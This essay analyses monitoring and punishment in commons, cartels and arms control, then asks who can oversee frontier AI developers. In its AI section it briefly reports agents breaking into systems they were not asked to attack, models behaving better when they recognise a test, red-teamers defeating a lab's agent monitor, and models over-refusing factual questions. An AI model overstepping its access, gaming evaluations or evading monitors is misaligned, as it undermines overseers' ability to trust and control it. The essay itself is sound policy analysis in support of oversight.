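If a violator has a 2 percent chance of being punished each season and an honest user has a 1 percent chance of being punished by mistake, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 to deter violations, instead of the 5,000 needed when no honest user is punished. An honest user then loses about 100 a season on average. If honest users are punished as often as violators, no penalty of any size deters anyone.

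Most of the people punished may also be innocent. If 50 of 1,000 users break the rule and the detection probability is 2 percent, monitoring catches one violator a season, while false alarms catch nine or ten honest users. At a detection probability of 50 percent, it would catch 25 violators with the same number of false alarms. Honest users who can see that the penalties fall mostly on other honest users have little reason to think the system protects them.

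People punish even when they doubt the evidence. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had groups of four play ten rounds of a game in which each player could put up to 20 units into a common fund. Every unit in the fund paid 0.4 units to each member. Players then saw a report of what each of the others had given, and most groups could pay to punish. In some groups every report was accurate, in others one report in ten was a random number, and in others half were. With more false reports, players punished more often but more mildly, so free riders lost little and many contributors lost something. Groups with one false report in ten did about as well as groups that could not punish. Groups with half their reports false did worse, although they could have avoided the loss by punishing nobody.

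In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment with false records, players who were punished despite having contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round, which suggests one reason for the damage. Very heavy penalties may also deter less than expected-value calculations imply. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, by Baumann and Friehe, reports an experiment in which potential violators responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found that a sanctioning system could not raise cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

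### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sometimes users can see that something is wrong but not who caused it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that the price stays high. A cartel has to police itself, since no court will enforce its agreement. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. The price falls both when a firm secretly produces more and when customers buy less for other reasons.

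In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, every firm keeps to its restricted output. When the price drops below it, every firm switches to the output it would choose without an agreement, and profits fall. After a fixed number of weeks they return to the restricted output, regardless of the price in the meantime. A firm that overproduces earns more this week but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if that extra risk costs the firm at least as much as it gains by overproducing.

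Green and Porter illustrated the pattern with an industry that observes a price every week and has a 2.5 percent chance of entering a ten-week price war in any normal week. It has about one price war a year. An example with invented profits illustrates how this can sustain the agreement. Suppose each firm earns 10 in a normal week and 4 in a week of price war. Over 40 normal weeks and ten weeks of war, it averages 8.8 a week. A price war costs it 4.8 a week relative to that average, or 48 over ten weeks. If a firm gains 2 by cheating for a week but raises the chance of a price war from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, the added risk costs it 2.4 on average, so it doesn't cheat. If price wars lasted only five weeks, the added risk would cost it about 1.3, so it would cheat.

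No firm ever cheats in this model, and every firm knows it, so when the price collapses they can all infer that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, a firm could overproduce without risk and the agreement would no longer be worth keeping. No firm gains by holding back its own output during the price war, since its rivals would still be producing heavily.

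Green and Porter also showed that repeated price wars could be what kept a cartel going, whereas economists had taken them as a sign that firms kept trying to form one and failing. They thought American railways in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well, and Porter's separate estimates for rail freight resembled the figures in their example. But they conceded that few industries would fit. In their model, firms cannot single out a suspect, and everything except a firm's own output is public.

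A commons can fit the model better than most industries do, but the punishment is riskier there. Irrigators who see only the level of a shared reservoir could agree to abandon rationing for a month whenever it fell too low. If they did so in a drought, they might empty the reservoir, whereas a cartel that fights for ten weeks loses profits and can start again. The fixed length of the punishment is still a useful idea for a commons, because it lets cooperation survive mistakes that would end it under a permanent trigger strategy.

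### When each party sees something different

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they all start and stop price wars together. Cooperation is harder to sustain when each party's evidence is private. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a two-stage example, in which two partners first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to remain on good terms. In the second stage, each does best by matching the other.

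Suppose each partner privately receives a good or a bad signal about the other, the signals are occasionally wrong, and one partner's errors are unrelated to the other's. Ann expects Ben to cooperate, so when she receives a bad signal she assumes it is an error. She also learns nothing from it about what Ben has seen. He is probably still friendly, so her best choice is to stay friendly too. But if both partners ignore bad signals, either can cheat without consequence. Wolitzky proves that under these conditions both cheat in the first stage of any equilibrium where each has a single best choice, even if the signals are almost never wrong.

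Partners can coordinate their responses to suspected violations if the signals are public, or nearly so, because a partner who sees a bad signal can then expect the other to have seen it and to act on it. Partners can also announce what they have seen, which lets them respond to a common record. A village meeting where farmers compare the state of their fields helps create such a record, even if nobody learns for certain who took the water.

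People cooperate more than the theorem implies. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared players with accurate, noisy public and noisy private information. Players sustained cooperation in all three cases, using more complex and more lenient strategies when the information was noisy. One possible reason is that the theorem needs Ann to be certain that Ben has cooperated. A player who thinks some partners cheat will take a bad signal seriously, which makes cheating risky.

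### How suspicion ends a commitment

Serious doubts about whether others are complying can themselves do harm. When violations are hard to see, a user whose commitment depends on others' compliance has to infer what they are doing from the state of the resource.

Suppose an irrigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that cheating is widespread. If everyone complies, the water is low in three seasons out of ten because of dry weather. If cheating is widespread, it is low in nine out of ten. One season of low water should raise her estimate to 25 percent, a second to 50 percent and a third to 75 percent. Her reasoning is correct, but there may have been no theft, only three dry seasons in a row. If she and others now take extra water, they will cause the next shortage themselves, and it will confirm what everyone suspected.

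The neighbours cannot easily reassure her. A farmer accused of stealing at night has no way to show that he was asleep, and a thief would deny it too. Better weather helps, since one good season after two low ones would bring her estimate down from 50 percent to about 13 percent. It also helps if the group decides in advance how many bad seasons it will tolerate, because its members then know that one bad season won't lead the others to give up.

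### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows how little a promise can achieve without a way to check it. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty created no inspectors and no organisation to receive evidence. A state that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government therefore faced almost no risk of detection and could expect almost no penalty.

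The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies. At about the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a large weapons programme, which went on to employ tens of thousands of people. Concealment was easy because a laboratory that studies anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that studies it for a weapon, and the same fermenters can be used for both.

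A deadly accident in 1979 did not settle whether the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government suspected a breach, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Proof from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

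Suspicion probably helped to keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. But the United States did not restart its own programme when it suspected the Soviet one. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. American restraint was not a contingent commitment, which may be why the convention survived such a large breach. A ban on a weapon that both sides badly wanted would have been less likely to survive.

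Governments later negotiated a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violators and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections arise because legal and illegal activity look alike, so inspectors will miss some violations unless they are very intrusive.

### Rules about things people can see

The simplest solution is to regulate actions that others can see, as Murcia's irrigators do when they limit gate times. A fishing community cannot count the fish in every hold, but it can make rules about place, season and gear. Such rules also leave less room for false alarms, because it is clear whether a boat is in a closed bay. Baland and Platteau note in their FAO chapter that open-sea fisheries, forests and groundwater are hard to monitor even when the group of users is small, so such rules are most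 useful for these resources.

Size also affects monitoring. In a Philippine survey cited in the FAO chapter, 80 percent of irrigation systems under 50 hectares managed without formal guards, compared with 30 percent of those over 100 hectares. Users of long-lived irrigation systems have often dealt with size by dividing the system into three or four tiers. A few families share each small branch and can watch it themselves, and monitors for the larger system only have to check how much water enters the branch.

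A rule about easily observed behavior limits harm only to the extent that the behavior and the harm are linked, and users have an incentive to find ways around the rule that weaken the link. Managers of the Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska relied partly on closing the season once the fleet had caught enough. More and faster boats joined, and by the early 1990s the fleet was taking a year's catch in the main areas in two or three days. Crews fished without sleep and in bad weather, and most of the catch had to be frozen. Compliance with the season was easy to see, but the season no longer did much to limit fishing effort. In 1995 the managers gave each owner a share of the catch, although it is harder to check how much an owner has caught than whether a boat is fishing out of season.

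### One record for everybody

Users can instead pay for a measurement that they all trust. For decades, companies and cities pumped water from several groundwater basins beneath Los Angeles faster than rain replaced it, until seawater began to seep in. Each pumper could see the water falling in his own wells, but didn't know how much the others took or how much they could all pump without depleting the basin. The law also encouraged pumping, because continuous pumping could earn a superior right to the water, depending on whether the basin had held a surplus at the time. Lawyers advised their clients to pump all they could use and defend their rights later.

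In the basins that Ostrom studied, the pumpers first formed associations, which charged modest dues and commissioned technical studies of the basin, so that pumpers could work from one set of facts instead of their own private information. They then went to court and negotiated a limit for each pumper. The court appointed a watermaster, a service of the state's water department, to monitor how much each one pumped and publish the results every year. Pumpers pay two-thirds of the cost and can ask the court to replace the watermaster if it becomes too expensive. The engineers who attend the associations' meetings have their own information and question officials closely.

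An annual report of this kind lets every producer see that the others have kept to their limits, which supports contingent commitments. Ostrom found that the producers mostly needed only modest, informal sanctions. The arrangement also cost little relative to what it saved. In 1985 an acre-foot of water (about 1.2 million litres) cost between $185 and $236 in the three basins, including management. Replacing the groundwater with imported water would have raised the cost to about $740 or more.

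The basins had advantages that many commons lack. Wells stay in place, and all the water a producer takes comes up through them. The pumpers also had a court that could bind everyone and a state that paid a third of the watermaster's costs. Even so, overpumping continued for several decades before they agreed, and the litigation was expensive. Shared measurement works less well where users can take the resource from many places, or where they refuse to let anyone measure.

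### Cheaper confessions

A group can also try to get violators to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell analysed a rule under which someone who admits a breach pays a smaller penalty for certain, while someone who hides it risks the full one. With a full penalty of 5,000 and a detection probability of 2 percent, concealment costs 100 on average. If the penalty for confessing is 100 or slightly less, violators confess. Breaking the rule is about as attractive as before, but inspectors need to check only the people who have not confessed. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a small chance of the full penalty.

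Many laws encourage violators to report themselves by penalizing those who don't. American companies that release hazardous substances must report the release, and failure to do so can bring a fine or prison on top of any penalty for the release itself. Laws against leaving the scene of an accident work in the same way.

The saving from confessions depends on how many people break the rule. Among 1,000 users, inspecting 2 percent means 20 inspections a season. If 100 users break the rule and confess, inspecting 2 percent of the other 900 takes 18. A commons where most people comply would therefore save almost nothing on inspections, although its members would learn how many breaches there had been, which inspectors alone could only estimate. Kaplow and Shavell also pointed out that confessions save little where guards watch everyone at once. A roadside police officer or a canal guard has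 to be there however many people confess.

Confession cannot replace detection either. The smaller penalty for confessing has to match what a concealer can expect to lose, so a group that detects nothing cannot penalize a confessor. If inspections produce false alarms, everyone punished for hiding a breach is innocent, because in the model every violator confesses. As in the cartel, the group has to keep punishing people it has good reason to think are blameless, because violators would otherwise stop confessing. A village seems unlikely to do this for long.

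### Charging everyone for the total

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total harm even when nobody can trace it to individuals. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a scheme for controlling pollution that runs off many farms into one lake. The regulator measures the pollution in the lake, charges every farm when it is above a target, and pays every farm when it is below.

Suppose ten farms drain into a lake. Each unit of fertiliser that washes in causes 50 in damage and saves the farm it came from 30. If the farms split the charge for the damage, an extra unit costs the farm only 5, so it keeps polluting. Segerson's scheme charges every farm the full 50. A farm that lets in an extra unit then pays 50 to save 30, so it has reason to stop polluting regardless of what its neighbours do and whether or not anyone can identify it as the source.

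Random noise does not undermine the incentive. After a wet year that leaves the lake four units over the target, every farm pays 200, even though all may have been careful. After a dry year, every farm receives money, and if the target is well chosen, the charges and payments balance over time. The scheme also gives neighbours a reason to watch one another, because each pays in full for anyone's carelessness.

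The payments can be large compared with the harm. When the lake is one unit over the target, the ten farms together pay 500 for damage worth 50, and a small farm could go bankrupt after a few wet years. The payments for staying below the target may lead farms to cut far more than the lake requires, because if the ten agree to cut one extra unit, one of them gives up 30 and together they collect 500. Honest farmers may also resent paying for a neighbour's breach, which is the kind of resentment graduated sanctions try to avoid.

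Florida has used a milder version. A 1994 law required farms south of Lake Okeechobee, as a group, to cut the phosphorus in the water leaving their district by 25 percent. It also taxed each acre and granted credits against the tax if the district beat the target. The district has usually done so by a wide margin. But the law also made each farm adopt specific practices to limit run-off, so the collective incentive may explain only part of the reduction.

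### Paying insiders to talk

The people who help to commit a violation often know it well, even when outsiders cannot see it. Suppose five people know about a breach and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The penalty needed to offset a gain of 100 is then about 244, compared with 5,000 when the chance of detection is 2 percent. Rewards and immunity for people who report raise the chance of detection, which heavier penalties cannot do.

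Governments try to uncover cartels by giving members a reason to report one another. Since 1993 the United States Department of Justice has automatically given immunity to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. The others get no such guarantee, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In the vitamin cartel case, Rhône-Poulenc cooperated and escaped a fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche agreed in 1999 to pay $500 million. The policy targets the trust that firms in Green and Porter's model rely on, though a rise in applications does not prove that there are fewer cartels.

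Immunity can also make it safer for a company to join an illegal scheme, since it may plan to confess if the scheme goes badly. According to Angelucci and Han, programmes for companies often protect the employees involved as well, while programmes that reward employees for reporting on their own are rare. As a result, many of the people who know most are offered no reward for reporting. Such rewards also give people a reason to invent accusations, so the group needs to check documents or other evidence before it pays.

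Relying on people to report violations fails when only the violator knows, as when a farmer opens his irrigation gate at night, or when reporting is too dangerous. Thousands of people knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they worked under military secrecy in a state that controlled who could leave. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to defect from the programme, did so about 15 years after it began to expand.

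## Who watches AI developers, and can they watch one another?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do their riskiest work out of public view. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to maintain safeguards. A developer could break these promises by training a model without the safeguards, using a model internally without disclosing it, or skipping tests before a release. Each has a reason to do so if it would get ahead, but each would keep its promises more willingly if it knew its rivals were keeping theirs.

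Skipped tests are the easiest of these breaches to notice. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a safety report, and researchers can run their own tests on the public version. But outsiders cannot see whether the company ran a reported test properly or left out a bad result. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Internal use is even harder to see, because a company can use a model to write its code for months before customers hear of it.

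Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model miss so much. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. By then the model may have been working inside the company for a long time, and could already have done harm there if it was working against its developers. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everything its models do. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo tests models for covert disobedience and wants developers to let its staff in, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its main example is strong. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The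 problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it.

A good monitor on a canal can watch with little effort, has a motive to do so, and answers to the people the rule protects. Most candidates for monitoring AI developers lack at least one of these qualities.

### Rivals

In Ostrom's cases, the farmers who watched most reliably were those next in line for the water. AI developers have a similar motive to watch one another, because they lose customers to a company that releases a model early by skipping tests. They also have staff who can judge what they see.

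In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. Both published their results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, to be at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both did well at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but testers could trick them into breaking their rules more easily than they could trick o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which reduced their errors but made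 them less useful.

The exercise showed that rivals can test each other with little extra work, because they already have the tests, and that they will report faults in public. But it covered only models already on sale. Neither company saw the other's training, internal use or unreleased models, and neither was checking whether the other had kept a promise. The practice does not seem to have become regular. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, was still calling for American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

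Rivals also have a motive to expose only some breaches. Suppose a developer skips a month of tests and so takes $100 million of business from each of five competitors. Each competitor would gain by exposing the breach even if checking cost several million dollars. If the developer instead saves $5 million by neglecting security, criminals might steal its model. The public bears that risk and competitors lose almost nothing, so they have little reason to check. Rivals may also allege breaches that never happened, since an accusation alone can reduce a competitor's sales. Two developers that both have lapses to hide may prefer to say nothing about each other, like two farmers who let each other overrun their irrigation turns.

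### Warnings, secrets and antitrust

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their safeguards and worrying new abilities in their models. For example, a member can use it to warn its rivals about a new trick for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. The agreement is not designed to show whether members are keeping their own safety commitments.

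Trade secrets are one reason rivals share so little. A farmer who watches her neighbour's gate learns nothing she could use to take his business. An OpenAI engineer with a desk at Anthropic could check its training better than almost any outsider, but would also learn the methods that make its models good.

Antitrust law also makes it harder for AI developers to monitor one another. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity warnings was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is riskier, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. Companies that shared information about unreleased models to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement would be monitoring one another as cartel members do.

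Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, since a developer is free to give access to an outsider who isn't a competitor.

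### Evaluators inside the company

In the first of three steps in Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for the others. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

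On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but that publishing some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It says the evaluators should be experts, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

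OpenAI followed in November, making narrower agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, testing, for example, the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Mowshowitz thought the evaluators credible and gave OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to, but he argued that access to selected materials for selected questions fell short of what Altman had promised.

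The agreement also limits what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against false alarms based on gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what evaluators can do with conversations, which are often how an insider learns that something has gone wrong.

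Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is further from being an independent monitor. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thought looked like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

Gyges (2026) answered no to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

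The last of these objections is the most serious. Ostrom's monitors lived among the people they watched, and this did not ruin their work, because the other users could dismiss them. METR monitors Anthropic, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. He did call on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included them in a proposal for legislation. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make them compulsory.

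### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before its staff moved into the company. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about how far AI was speeding up research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

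In October METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

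METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list much of the evidence it could not discuss.

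Anthropic therefore cannot veto METR's verdict, but it can redact most of the evidence for it. This matters less to readers who trust METR. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. A sceptical outsider cannot check whether METR weighed it well.

Even so, the access revealed something no outsider could have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and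 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public version made Anthropic seem further from doubling its speed, and more certain of that, than the private one did, though nobody had lied.

METR has also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses in it.

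An evaluator with access to every developer could tell each of them whether the others were keeping to their limits without revealing how any of them worked, as the watermaster did for the pumpers of Los Angeles. The pumpers, however, had agreed on a limit for each of them in a common unit. The developers have no common limit, and METR enters each company on different terms and asks different questions there. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Without repeatable tests, different verdicts on two companies may reflect only different methods.

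### Auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to adopt technical controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, give an internal team the authority to run those controls, bring in independent auditors or evaluators, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

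The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

| What each company has agreed to | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
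| Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee, which will check compliance | January 2027 |

All the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought the accord was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, less kindly summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

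Under these commitments, the company hires its own auditor. The auditor's reports go to the board committee that also oversees the internal team, according to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026). The auditor therefore answers to directors who answer to shareholders. The dated commitments do not include publishing the reports, so rival developers may never see the results, even though their willingness to comply may depend on them.

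Two people in the auditing business have objected. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors and called this a giant loophole (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that without rules for auditors, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both would probably gain from rules that favoured established firms, but their reasoning is sound. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the client for five years and thinks a damning report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. Writing the report would cost the auditor about $7.5 million in expected fees. A competitor known to be lenient can charge less and win the work.

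*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides good evidence on how to make auditors more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is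 safe, so an AI auditor has more room to be lenient.

The Los Angeles pumpers also paid for most of their own monitoring, but a court appointed the watermaster. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

### Employees and state agencies

Employees often know more than outside inspectors because they see the training runs and the skipped tests in the course of their work, much as the next farmer in an irrigation rotation sees the gate when she comes for her water. According to company emails that The New York Times obtained, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and executives did not act on them.

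Employees can easily watch what their company does, but those who report it may lose their careers, their friends at work and valuable shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them. Few people will repeat a warning if it only brings them trouble. Some resign and warn in public, though they can then no longer see what happens inside the company. An Anthropic researcher did this in September 2026, and the warning helped to start the discussion in which Amodei, Altman and Musk all agreed that AI development should slow down.

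California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report the most serious risks if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem has weaker protection. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

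California's duty to report internal risks is unusual because it covers the conduct that outsiders find hardest to see. But the office that receives the reports depends on what the company chooses to find and write down. The law also keeps the reports out of public records, which protects trade secrets but gives developers little assurance that their competitors are complying. The reports may still help the state deter violations. The penalties behind these laws are useful only when a violation comes to light.

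### A brokerage regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another kind of monitor in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a similar body to test advanced models before companies deployed them.

FINRA resembles the long-lived commons in some ways. Its members fund it, its board includes both industry members and outsiders, and it can fine or expel members. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules, and federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a broker cannot escape its inspectors by resigning. A body monitoring AI developers without such legal backing would have to rely on developers that could leave when it criticised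 them.

The body under discussion would also test models before deployment, so it might miss unsafe training and internal use unless its inspectors could enter earlier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wanted common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults testers find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns about evaluators whose findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

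| Monitor | What it can see | Ease of watching | Reason to report a breach | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Released models | Easy, with tests they already have | To stop a competitor gaining from it | Their own shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Easy once inside, but they have few staff | Mission and reputation | Their own boards, though the developer can end their access |
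| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract covers | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Reputation, weighed against losing the client | The developer's board committee |
| Employees | Their own part of the work | A by-product of the job | Conscience and fear of an accident | Their employer |
| State agencies | What developers report | Easy, but they see little for themselves | Legal duty | Elected governments |
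| Standards body (proposed) | Models before deployment | Depends on the access that members must give | Its duty to enforce the rules | Its members, and a government agency if it copies FINRA |

Embedded evaluators see more than any other outsider, but the developer can send them away. State agencies, the most independent monitors, observe the least directly. Developers could combine the evaluators' view with the agencies' independence if the law guaranteed the evaluators' access, as the FRONTIER Act would.

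### Should developers police one another?

Nuclear power offers the best precedent for peer monitoring in a dangerous industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include engineers from other companies, who know where crews cut corners when they are tired. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) takes its title from the companies' motive, which was that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Executives learned how their plants ranked against the others, and a poor ranking embarrassed them in front of their peers.

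AI developers share some of this motive, because a catastrophe at one company would probably bring severe regulation for all of them. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Nuclear power differed from AI in two important ways. Electricity companies at that time mostly served separate territories, so visiting engineers rarely worked for a competitor, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers. The institute also had a government regulator behind it, and peer pressure was much stronger once the regulator had acted. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after finding that operators were sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left the following year, after the institute took its criticisms to the board.

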